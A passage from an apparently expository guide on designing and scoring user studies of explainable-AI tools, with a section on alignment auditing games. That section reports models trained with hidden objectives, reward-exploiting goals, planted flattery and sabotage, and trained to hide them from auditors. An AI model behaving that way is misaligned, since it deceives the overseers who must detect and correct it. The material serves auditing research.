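Two years later, *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) tested alterfactuals on a real image classifier that distinguished ankle boots from sneakers. The 131 participants did the same kinds of task, but the results were reversed. People who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, predicted the classifier's outputs better than the other groups, but were not significantly better at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones.

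Familiarity may explain part of the difference. People already know what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, and those without explanations identified the relevant features well. The answer key may also have been wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. They decided that the width of the boot shaft and the shoe's colour were irrelevant partly from LIME and SHAP, so they were testing one kind of explanation against the output of two others. With a table, they could have checked the key by changing each input and observing the model's output, but changing only the width of a boot shaft in a photograph is much harder.

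Alterfactuals would not help users find redundancy. In the model with two copies, both x1 and x2 affect the output, so an alterfactual would leave both unchanged. If the weights were 4 and 0, it would change x2 freely. This would correctly show that the model does not use x2, but users would not learn that x2 could replace x1.

### Watching what users change

Researchers can also infer what people understand from their behavior. Hoque and Mueller gave 18 people without machine-learning expertise a target output for a model, such as a house price of $25,000 instead of $35,000, and asked them to reach it with as few and as small changes to the inputs as possible. The researchers then counted the changes participants made to inputs that could not affect the result.

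Each person used two interfaces built on the same model. One showed SHAP charts, while the other, a simplified version of the researchers' Outcome-Explorer, showed a diagram of which inputs influence which others. In the model, one input could affect the price through another. For example, industrialisation influences property tax, which influences the price. Once a user sets the tax directly, industrialisation no longer affects the price through tax, and the diagram blurs the line connecting industrialisation to tax.

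| Average per person | SHAP | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to inputs with no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 |

Participants made significantly fewer useless changes with the diagram than with SHAP, but the total number of changes did not differ significantly. About 45% of the changes with SHAP were to inputs that made no difference, compared with 29% with the diagram. SHAP had given these inputs zero importance, but participants changed them anyway. Some thought the inputs might matter later or affect the result indirectly. That was a reasonable guess, because these inputs had affected the result through other inputs until the user fixed those.

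Counting the changes users make avoids suggesting to them that an input might be irrelevant, which a direct question would do. But someone may change an input to confirm that it does nothing, as a researcher would, so a useless change isn't always a sign of misunderstanding. Hoque and Mueller's instruction to keep changes to a minimum makes such checks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### How little is known about redundancy

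The closest follow-up to the duplicated-column test is *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, in which Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used algorithms in place of people. They trained the algorithms to decide whether a model's data contained two redundant inputs. For the version without redundancy, they randomised one of the two columns so that it no longer matched the other. They also varied the share of records in which the columns matched.

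| What the algorithm received | Correct when 10% of records matched | Correct when 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 74.7% | 99.7% |
| GAM | 56.5% | 71.9% |
| LIME | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Predictions without explanations | 57.6% | 58.8% |

SHAP values therefore contain signs of redundancy that an algorithm can learn to recognise from labelled examples. People may not be able to recognise them. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but they did test people on the missing-values fault from Kaur and colleagues' study, with 20 participants for each display. After 15 practice cases with feedback, participants who saw SHAP charts were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for those who saw only predictions. SHAP helped, but an algorithm given the same kind of information had scored 100%. People would probably do worse than the algorithm on redundancy too.

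Recent user studies have not tested whether people can find inputs that could be dropped. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), 20 people generated and interpreted three kinds of explanation, but no task involved finding an unnecessary input. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for explaining a heart disease model. They asked participants which input contributed most to a patient's prediction, but not which the model could do without. Only five of the ten participants gave usable answers. Four of the five named the correct input when using the chatbot, but with the dashboard all five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients. If people confuse one patient's ranking with the overall one, they are unlikely to work out from either that two inputs overlap.

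The reactions of three data scientists to the education columns appear to be the only direct evidence on whether people notice redundant inputs, and none of the eleven participants had to say which column the model could do without. A better test would ask that question and include a version of the data with one column randomised, as Chen and colleagues did, to catch people who report an overlap that isn't there. It should also give some participants a plain table of correlations between the inputs. The table would make a duplicated column obvious, so an explanation tool that can't match it is of little use for this task.

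## Choosing participants and comparison conditions

Researchers can't tell much from an explanation tool's score until they compare it with something. If 60% of loan officers using a tool name postcode as the proxy, some of them might have done so without it. A plain table of correlations is one of several possible comparisons.

### What each comparison rules out

Suppose researchers test attribution charts for the invented lender's faulty model on 100 people and show four other groups of 100 something else. The counts below are also invented.

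| What the group sees | Named postcode | What a clear lead over this group would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution charts (the tool) | 60 | – |
| Predictions only | 35 | General knowledge and the predictions account for the whole score |
| Placebo charts of random numbers | 42 | Any chart would help, by listing the inputs or making people look longer |
| Plain table of approval and repayment rates for each input | 58 | People only needed the data |
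| Rival interface | 64 | The lender would do as well with the other product |

With groups this size, a difference of fewer than about 14 people could easily be due to chance. The group given charts did clearly better than the predictions-only and placebo groups, so the charts' content helped. It did not do clearly better than the group given the table, which takes almost no effort to make. A study that used only the predictions-only group for comparison would have missed this.

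Placebo explanations are still uncommon in this field, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). Earlier examples include the map of eye-catching regions in the husky and wolf rerun and, in effect, the rearranged input names shown to data scientists. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a more convincing kind. Participants saw SHAP values and judged how large a model's error was. Some also got a written explanation, which for one group described a different case. Participants were right 45.0% of the time without any text, 45.8% with text about the wrong case and 47.9% with text about the right one. None of these differences was significant, so there was no sign that the text added anything to the SHAP values. In the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, however, people who received useful explanations earned higher puzzle scores than people who received placebos.

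An explanation from another case would be a poor placebo for a detection task. If the lender's researchers showed participants a different applicant's chart from the same faulty model, the chart could still give postcode a large attribution and reveal the proxy. The researchers would need to use random numbers or a chart from the sound model as the placebo.

### A placebo that scored 60%

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) found in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* that chance can be a misleading baseline. They asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to compare models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten rounds, participants saw two models' predictions and errors for one listing, with a bar chart of the inputs that were important to each model. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

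The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the correct choice. The Los Angeles model had looked better in the usual check, which used listings from its own city.

Each participant saw one kind of chart throughout, showing either SHAP values, the weights of a simple model (ridge or lasso regression, both weighted sums), or random numbers as a placebo. Some participants compared models with 19 inputs, and others compared models with 27.

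| Chart | Correct with 19 inputs | Correct with 27 inputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

In the placebo condition, participants saw random numbers, which carry no information about a model, and were still right 60.2% of the time with 27 inputs. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose whichever model had the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned them not to rely on this. That strategy gives the correct answer in six of the ten rounds with 27 inputs and five of the ten with 19, which almost exactly matches the placebo scores. SHAP's 69.5% is nearly 20 points above a coin toss but only about nine above the placebo, so a researcher who compared it with chance alone would overestimate how much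 the charts helped.

The experiment is less informative about which kind of chart is best, because the groups judged different pairs of models and SHAP users had the easier comparison with both sets of inputs. With 27 inputs, the models behind the SHAP charts had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the New York test, while the ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 inputs, the ridge models were almost tied at 0.45 and 0.44, so participants had hardly any difference to detect. There was also no group without charts, so the experiment can't show whether the placebo helped or harmed.

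### Who sees what, and when

Each participant uses one interface in a between-subjects study and all of them in a within-subjects study. The within-subjects design requires fewer people because it cancels out differences in ability. But a loan officer who discovers with one interface that postcode is a proxy will remember it when using the next. Researchers therefore need a second block of questions that is equally hard but has different answers.

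Researchers need to match the blocks carefully, because in the Airbnb experiment the choice of listing affected people's success more than almost anything else that Dinu and colleagues measured. For a detection task, researchers could plant different faults in two models. Half of the participants would use the charts on the first model and the plain table on the second, and the other half would do the reverse. Varying which interface comes first would keep practice from favouring one of them.

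Researchers also have to decide whether to warn participants that the model may be faulty, because someone deciding whether to deploy a model may not be looking for a fault. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of the participants in their dog-breed study.

Taking the tool away before the test prevents participants from reading the answer off the screen, but the score then depends partly on memory. Leaving it available is usually more realistic, because the lender's officers would have the tool open when they made their decision. The test then needs questions whose answers the tool doesn't display directly.

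Too little training makes an unfamiliar interface look worse than it is, while too much can teach participants the answer. Having every group practise on an unrelated model for the same length of time reduces both problems. Paying a bonus for correct answers encourages effort, but participants will put that effort into whatever earns the bonus.

### Forty-two people and a poor bicycle model

Kruschel and colleagues ran a small study that shows how these choices affect a result. They used Prolific to recruit 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions, in areas such as marketing and operations. The participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals with help from the model the researchers had trained on too little data. Everyone saw the model's forecasts and charts of how each input raised or lowered them. One randomly chosen group could also question a chat assistant, built on an OpenAI language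 model, that had access to the forecasting model. The other group got a fixed set of questions and answers about how to read the charts.

After a tutorial, the researchers told everyone that the model was imperfect. Participants then made 16 practice forecasts and learned after each one how far off they and the model had been. The researchers had chosen eight cases that the model predicted well and eight that it predicted badly. For the test, participants made a new set of forecasts without feedback or help, then answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Eight were about how the model worked, and in the other eight participants had to pick the range of an input where the model made large errors.

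| Measure | Chat | Fixed guidance | Everyone | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error (rentals) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 99.31 | 120.56 (the model) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | about 48% | 20% (chance) |
| Error ranges found | 34% | 31% | about 33% | 17% (chance) |

Participants made significantly better forecasts than the model and made only modest use of either kind of assistance. The two interfaces did not differ significantly on any measure.

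Beating the model isn't evidence that the charts helped. Participants had practised with feedback and knew that the model made mistakes. The model wrongly predicted higher demand in strong wind, and participants could guess that fewer people cycle then. People with the same practice but no charts might have done as well. Kruschel and colleagues plan to vary the charts, the feedback and the assistance separately in a larger study that includes a group without assistance.

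The error ranges are better evidence of understanding, because the correct answers depend on this particular model. Still, participants found only about a third of the ranges, possibly in part because of how they were paid. They earned £7.46 plus a bonus of up to £8.00, but the bonus depended only on their forecasts, so remembering where the model failed earned them no extra money.

### What 42 people could have detected

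The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the study could reliably detect. The groups' forecast errors differed by 2.86 rentals, with a test statistic of 0.46. Dividing the first number by the second gives a standard error of about 6.2 rentals, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study with new people. A study this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 2.9 times the standard error, or 18 rentals, which is close to the participants' entire advantage of 21 rentals over the model.

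The study could reliably have detected a difference between the interfaces only if it was nearly as large as participants' total improvement over the model. The 95% confidence interval runs from chat being about 10 rentals better to about 15 rentals worse. For the error ranges, a similar calculation puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at about 14 percentage points, or one more correct answer out of eight, though rounding in the published averages makes this less certain.

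Kruschel and colleagues write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed difference was small. That doesn't follow, because the uncertainty around a small observed difference can still include a large true one. Individual participants' errors had a standard deviation of about 20 rentals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 rentals, the study would need

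people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 16 × (20 ÷ 5)² = 256

That is more than 500 people in total, so the study leaves open whether chat helps.

### Chat against dashboard

Chat had looked much better in earlier work. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a system that translates a typed question into a command, runs the command on the model and reports the result in a sentence. They compared it with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard, using a model that predicts diabetes. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it.

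Every participant had a tutorial for each interface and answered a matched block of five questions with each. They could also answer "Could not determine". Slack and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the questions people answered, so choosing "Could not determine" didn't lower an interface's accuracy. Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the share of all questions that people got right.

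| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, chat | Machine-learning group, dashboard | Machine-learning group, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct among all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

Chat was also faster, with a median of 76 seconds per question against 159 on the dashboard. But a typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a certain patient, and a participant could type that into the chat and copy the reply. Nearly half of the mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for one patient. To answer these, users had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs. The study is good evidence that chat makes information easier to find, but it did not test whether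 people could use the information to discover a fault nobody had asked about.

The content of the explanations may have differed too, because Slack and colleagues designed TalkToModel to choose among several versions of LIME and SHAP. In their heart disease study of October 2026, Barbu and colleagues avoided this by using an identical model and explanation methods in a newer chat assistant and the same dashboard. Participants used both interfaces, in varying order, with different patients in each block. With either interface, they all correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one input.

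In the clearest result, four of the five people could name one patient's most important input with chat and none could with the dashboard. If the interfaces were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in eight. The blocks also weren't fully matched, since one asked people to describe the model and the other asked them to describe the dataset. One person, asked about the model, named the language model that ran the chat instead of the decision tree that made the predictions, a mistake that a dashboard user would be unlikely to make.

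Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) found firmer evidence for chat in a larger study, *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. They gave two groups the same explanations of a model that predicts income. One group clicked on preset questions and read the answers in a chat window, while the other got all the answers at once in a report. Before seeing any explanations, the groups were about equally good at predicting the outcome by intuition. In the final test, without explanations, the chat group predicted the model's outputs significantly better. Within that group, the people who improved most had asked more questions.

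This result comes from 107 of the 200 people recruited. Mindlin and colleagues excluded the rest for reasons such as finishing too quickly or failing attention checks. One check removed anyone who justified an answer with "Work Life Balance", a random input the researchers had added that had no effect on the prediction. A good explanation should prevent that mistake, so excluding the people who made it may have hidden part of one interface's advantage.

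Choosing what to ask may have made people think harder about the explanations. If so, the chat assistant for bicycle rentals could do little to help, because participants hardly used it. None of these four studies asked anyone to find a proxy, an underserved group or a redundant input.

### Lay users, data scientists and domain experts

Lay participants are cheap enough to recruit by the hundred, so they are suitable for testing whether a display is readable. It is unclear whether professionals would do better. In the TalkToModel study, the machine-learning group got about as many questions right on the dashboard as the healthcare workers, although 13 people are too few for a firm comparison. In the FairAware study, HR employees were no better than job seekers at naming the worst-treated group.

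Domain experts can notice faults that no chart would show. One participant in the heart disease study, who worked in Estonian primary care, pointed out that general practitioners there don't have access to one of the model's inputs, the number of major blood vessels visible in a type of X-ray imaging. A data scientist would probably not have known this.

That kind of knowledge makes a comparison group more important, because experts may find a planted fault without any tool. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) criticises an earlier study with experts for not isolating what the explanations added. In its own experiment, professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a model was unsure about, and popular explanation methods were ineffective.

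Experts are also hard to recruit in useful numbers. *Explaining AI Without Code* split its ten novices and ten experts between two versions of the task, which left five novices and five experts per version.

Participants in online studies can now also ask a language model for the answers. Barbu and colleagues paid participants €25 for properly completing a questionnaire unsupervised, and excluded five of the ten because of signs of AI assistance or other dishonesty. Supervised sessions would reduce this risk but cost more. A sensible plan is to test the display on lay people first to find problems with it, then run the main test under supervision with people who would make the deployment decision.

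### Teams and AI agents that search a language model

Researchers use a similar test for tools that inspect language models, although these models have no list of named inputs to check. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. The AI company Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its training was graded. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to establish which tools accounted for their success, and no team could play again once it knew the answer.

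AI agents can play any number of times because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, agents replayed the game and could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the rates may not carry over to others. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool that helps them may not help a human team.

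AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The comparison condition was an agent that could only chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

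| Added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes varied openings for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. When the researchers altered a model to make it more honest, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A tool's effect also depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model. On the set of models that was easiest to audit, tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. Testing only one kind of model could therefore have made these tools look either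 useful or harmful.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, in which the model continues a passage instead of answering a message, the agent never tried it. In other runs it saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, much as people looked at heatmaps and missed the planted signal. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools.

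Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a model without one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A researcher who didn't know which were which used an automated agent's reports and transcripts to classify all five correctly within two hours.

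The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but these findings got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. This was one auditor playing one game, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

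## Scoring the answers

Two research teams could collect identical answers and report different results if they mark the answers differently. Marking rules are easiest to defend if the team sets them before seeing any answers.

### What counts as a correct answer

The most lenient rule gives credit for getting through the task. *Explaining AI Without Code* describes a test of the explanation tools in DashAI, an open-source program for building models without writing code, and reports these success rates:

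| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Open the explanation dashboard | 100% |
| Produce and analyse a ranking of inputs by importance | 100% |
| Produce and analyse a chart of how one input affects predictions | 90% |
| Produce and analyse SHAP values for one case | 80% |
| Produce all three and compare them | 90% |

For the first task, participants only had to reach the right page. For the others, the explanation had to appear on the screen and the participant had to interpret it aloud. The success criteria don't mention whether the interpretation had to be right, and everyone had watched a video on how to read the charts. The success rates are good evidence that people can operate DashAI, but not that they learned anything true about the model. A loan officer could succeed at all five tasks and still think the invented lender's use of postcode was harmless. Only ten of the participants did the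 three single-chart tasks, so 80% probably means eight people.

Researchers can use an answer key to mark what people concluded about the model, provided the question matches the key exactly. In the heart disease study by Barbu and colleagues, dashboard users were asked about one patient but named the input that mattered most across all patients. Their answers would have been correct if the question had been "Which input matters most to the model?"

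Some questions have more than one correct answer. If the lender's retrained model performs just as well with either one of the two education columns removed, the answer key has to accept either column alone and reject the pair.

### Partial credit and vague answers

If the FairAware study had given full credit for naming an attribute instead of a group, and all 14 unclear answers had qualified, the score would have risen from 42 of 70 (60%) to 56 of 70 (80%). Half credit would have made it 70%. Someone who wrongly believed the algorithm disadvantaged men would also write "gender", so the answer doesn't show that the person read the result correctly. Full credit might still suit an organisation that only wants to know which attribute to investigate next.

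In *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, Son and Bolton (2025) compare two rules for scoring half-right statements. They score explanations of film recommendations, which claim both that a film has some feature and that the user likes that feature. When only one claim is right, their restrictive rule counts a mistake and their permissive rule counts a success. They suggest the restrictive rule when even a partly wrong recommendation would have consequences. By that reasoning, a test meant to inform deployment should use the restrictive score as its main result, though reporting both takes almost no extra work.

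A scoring rule can also be too generous to vague answers. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any expression of suspicion, so a participant who called every column "a bit odd" would have been credited with finding every fault, while one who gave a specific but wrong diagnosis might have got nothing. A tool that only made people uneasy could therefore score higher than one that helped them understand the model.

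### When people say they cannot tell

Suppose 100 loan officers look for the proxy with each of two tools, and "I can't tell" is one of the possible answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Can't tell | Right, of all | Right, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 71% |
| Second tool | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

The second tool scores higher if "can't tell" counts as wrong, and the first scores higher if researchers leave those answers out. Neither rule is right for every purpose. An officer who can't tell may ask a colleague, while one who is wrong may approve the model, so it is safest to publish the number of right, wrong and "can't tell" answers.

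People are also inconsistent about admitting ignorance. In FairAware's first understanding test, four participants wrote that they didn't know what "impact ratio" meant, but only one of them had chosen "I don't know" in the multiple-choice question about the term just before. Three others chose "I don't know" and then attempted an explanation, and two of those explanations were right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required participants to predict the model's output for every case. If participants had been allowed to skip cases, an explanation that was useful in only a few could have scored highly. However, participants who didn't know the answer had to guess.

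### Rubrics and raters

Free-text answers need a rubric, which lists what earns or loses marks. Two people should apply it separately to at least some of the answers, without knowing which tool each participant used. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

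Verheyden and colleagues had two researchers score 10% of the open answers in the understanding test, and one researcher then scored the rest. The two researchers' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.728. Kappa measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance, and the weighted version counts small disagreements less than large ones. In the unweighted version, if two raters each accept half of the answers, they are expected to agree on half by chance, so a kappa of 0.72 means that they agree on 86% and disagree on about one in seven.

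Two raters can agree closely while applying a poor rubric. FairAware's rubric gave full marks for "impact ratio" to anyone who mentioned that it concerns groups and compares a group with the most privileged one. In the first test, 29 people earned full marks, but 11 of them had failed to choose the right definition from the list. These 11 may have known roughly what the ratio was for without knowing how to read a value such as 0.75. They could also have copied the idea from the list, which was still on the screen.

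### Time and behaviour

A shorter time is better only if the answers are equally good. An officer who guesses between two options every ten seconds will average three correct answers a minute, while one who spends two minutes on each question and gets 90% right will average only 0.45. Combining speed and accuracy into a single rate therefore rewards guessing.

Long times are just as ambiguous. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants spent an average of 22 minutes in the control group, 34 with a dashboard, 45 and 52 with two conversational interfaces, and 62 with an agent built on a language model. The extra minutes could have gone into careful checking, reading long replies or working out what to ask. Across all five groups, people were right 64.5% of the time, less often than the AI that advised them (70%). Reporting times separately for right and wrong answers is more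 informative.

Researchers can also score what people do instead of what they say, such as their forecasts in the bicycle study. Kruschel and colleagues caution, however, that these forecasts may reflect common sense as well as understanding of the model. Click records are even harder to interpret. The number of times FairAware users hovered or clicked did not predict their understanding, and Verheyden and colleagues note that a person may hover over a chart because they are curious or lost.

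A behavioural score works best when the instructions leave only one sensible reason for an action. To test for redundancy, researchers could ask officers to delete as many inputs as they can without lowering the accuracy of the lender's model by more than half a percentage point. The researchers would then retrain the model on the remaining inputs. An officer who deleted years of schooling would pass, because accuracy would fall by a tenth of a point, but one who deleted both education columns would fail, because it would fall by about five points. The officer's reasons would not affect the score, even if they sounded good.

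### Correcting for guesses

When people choose from a list, some will be right by luck. Suppose that a share *k* of participants know the answer and the rest pick at random. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × chance

Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Zero means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. The correction makes it easier to compare questions with different numbers of options, such as the two sets in the bicycle study:

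| Question | Options | Score | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the model make large errors? | 6 | 33% | 17% | 0.19 |
| How does the model work? | 5 | 48% | 20% | 0.35 |

If the assumption about guessing holds, participants knew roughly a fifth of the error ranges and roughly a third of the facts about how the model worked.

When "I don't know" is an option, researchers can estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. In the first FairAware test, 40 people chose the right meaning of "impact ratio", 26 chose one of the three wrong meanings and four chose "I don't know". A random guess among the four meanings is three times as likely to be wrong as right, so if the 26 were guessing at random, about nine of the 40 would have guessed too, and about 31 would have known the answer.

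However, users seldom guess at random. The dashboard users in the heart disease study were all misled into the same mistake, which gives a corrected score below zero, worse than random guessing. Users can also beat chance with a simple strategy, such as always predicting that the model will give the true answer. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the model was right in only half of them.

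Pass marks also need to account for guessing. Verheyden and colleagues calculated that someone who guessed every answer would pass their screening test for HR employees about 10% of the time. If a study reports how many users passed a detection test, a few of them may have passed by guessing.

### Why researchers need a sound model

Researchers can't tell whether a participant found the fault or would call any model faulty unless they also test the participant on a sound model. Reporting a fault in the faulty model is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a fault in the sound model is a false alarm, and reporting no fault in it is a correct rejection.

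In this invented example, users of two tools say whether a model relies on a proxy:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (faulty model) | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms (sound model) | 60% | 20% |
| Hits minus false alarms | 20 points | 40 points |
| d′ | 0.59 | 1.09 |

Tool A's users also reported the fault in most of the sound models, so their reports depend less on whether the fault is there than the other users' reports do. A study with only the faulty model would not show this, and Tool A would come out 20 points ahead.

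The last row comes from signal detection theory, which treats each person as forming an impression of how suspicious a model looks and reporting a fault if the impression passes some threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the impressions that faulty and sound models produce, measured in units of their spread:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

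Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Tool A therefore gets 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, and Tool B gets 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. A second quantity, the criterion, measures how reluctant people are to report a fault:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion is −0.55 for Tool A, whose users report faults readily, and 0.29 for Tool B, whose users are more cautious. Tool B's users are also better at telling faulty models from sound ones. If they lowered their criterion until they raised false alarms on 60% of sound models, as Tool A's users do, signal detection theory predicts that they would catch about 91% of the faulty ones, compared with 80% for Tool A.

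An organisation that can't change its users' threshold might still prefer A. Among 100 faulty and 100 sound models, A's users catch 20 more faults and raise 40 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. If only one model in ten is faulty, A's users catch two more faults per 100 models and raise 36 more false alarms, so a missed fault would have to be more than 18 times as harmful.

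Real tools can differ in the same way. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed 139 people photos with their correct labels and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the prediction itself. Participants judged whether the model had been right, and it had been wrong half of the time. Treating a wrong prediction as the fault to be found gives these results for three of the six explanations, with d′ worked out from the published averages:

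| Explanation | Wrong predictions doubted (hits) | Right predictions doubted (false alarms) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP heatmap | 78% | 67% | 56% | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 42% | 22% | 60% | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence scores | 64% | 25% | 70% | 1.05 |

SHAP came last of the three on a mix of right and wrong predictions, because its users also doubted most of the right ones. It would have come first if the study had used only wrong predictions. The confidence scores, which are just numbers from the model's last layer, did best.

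Labarta and colleagues also describe a detection task by Achtibat and colleagues that used two image classifiers, only one of which exploited borders around the images. Users had to say whether a bias had affected the prediction, so the researchers could count both missed biases and false alarms. Explanations can cause false alarms as well as prevent them. Balayn et al. (2022) found that a wide range of explanations helped people identify bugs, but that people sometimes misread the explanations and reported the wrong bug because it fitted what they already believed.

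An answer that names the wrong input in a faulty model is harder to classify, because the person is right that there is a fault but wrong about which input is responsible. Researchers can score these two judgements separately by asking first whether the model relies on a proxy and then which input is the proxy. They can compute d′ from the answers to the first question and report how many of the hits also named the right input.

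d′ becomes infinite if a person has no misses or no false alarms. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) used a common remedy when measuring how well people distinguish fake videos from real ones. The researchers subtracted half a hit from anyone who identified all 27 fakes, making the hit rate 98.1% instead of 100%, and made a similar adjustment for anyone with no false alarms. This adjustment affects the score more when each person judges fewer models. For example, someone who finds all four faults in a set of four gets a hit rate of 87.5%.

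### Questions with several right answers

Suppose the lender's researchers plant three proxies (postcode, school attended and phone model) among eight inputs and ask each officer to list every proxy. Precision is the share of inputs on an officer's list that are proxies. Recall is the share of the three proxies that the officer listed. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

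| Officer's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, school attended | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% | 0.80 |
| Postcode, school attended, phone model, age, debt, income | 3/6 = 50% | 3/3 = 100% | 0.67 |
| All eight inputs | 3/8 = 38% | 3/3 = 100% | 0.55 |

The officer who listed everything would tie for first place on recall alone. F1 ranks the short, accurate list first, but it weights precision and recall equally, and a lender worried about discrimination might care more about the missed phone model than about three unnecessary investigations. Listing everything still scores 0.55 on F1, so researchers should compare scores with that baseline rather than with zero. A sound model has no proxies to find, so the useful measure is how many inputs people list anyway.

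These measures are easy to confuse with hit rates. Labarta and colleagues define sensitivity, another name for recall, with the formula for precision, although their results follow the correct definition.

### How many people a study needs

A score from a small sample is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The Wilson interval estimates that range from the observed share *p* and the number of people *n*. With *z* set to 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

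[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Unlike the simplest interval, the Wilson interval can't extend below zero when only one or two people succeed. For the three of eleven data scientists who noticed the redundant columns, it runs from about 10% to 57%, so the result doesn't establish that most data scientists would miss such columns. For FairAware's 42 of 70, the interval is about 48% to 71%. The lenient marking rule would give 80%, which is outside this range, so the choice of rule could affect the score more than chance differences in who took part.

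Comparing two tools takes more people than measuring one. If each person uses one tool and answers one question, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ requires roughly

people per tool = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | People per tool |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |

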